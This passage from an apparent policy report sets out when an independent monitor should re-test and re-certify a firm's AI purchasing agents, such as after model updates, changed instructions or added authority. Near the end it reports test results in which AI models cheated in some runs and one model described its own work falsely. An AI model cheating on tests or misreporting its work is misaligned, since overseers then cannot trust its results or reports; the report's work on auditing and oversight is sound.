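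- **The firm changes or retrains its model.** The monitor repeats the full set of tests and compares the results with the original ones. The developer would have to give notice of any update, since the firm might not notice one itself.
- **Someone changes the agents' instructions, targets, memory or tools.** The monitor replays past decisions that the change could affect. A new target can matter more than a new model.
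- **The agents gain authority**, such as a larger budget or the power to hire. The earlier tests did not cover those decisions.
- **Ordinary decisions start to diverge from audited ones.** The audit results are then no longer a reliable guide to the firm's conduct.
- **New evidence about the same model emerges elsewhere.** The fourth Claude incident took place in January but came to light in August, so a certification issued in between would have rested on an incomplete record even if nothing at the firm had changed.

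The standard may also change. Forethought notes that OpenAI's published rules for its models have a horizon of only zero to three months. A certification that an agent meets its developer's rules could therefore be out of date within about three months, so the settlement should state its own requirements.

Frequent reviews could delay a firm's move from an older model to one that behaves better. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, though Fable seemed more honest than it was because it sometimes described its own work falsely. A monitor could limit the delay by running automatic tests within days of any change and reserving a full review for a new model or a serious incident. Until the review of a new model was complete, the firm could use that model for small purchases and the certified one for large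 ones.
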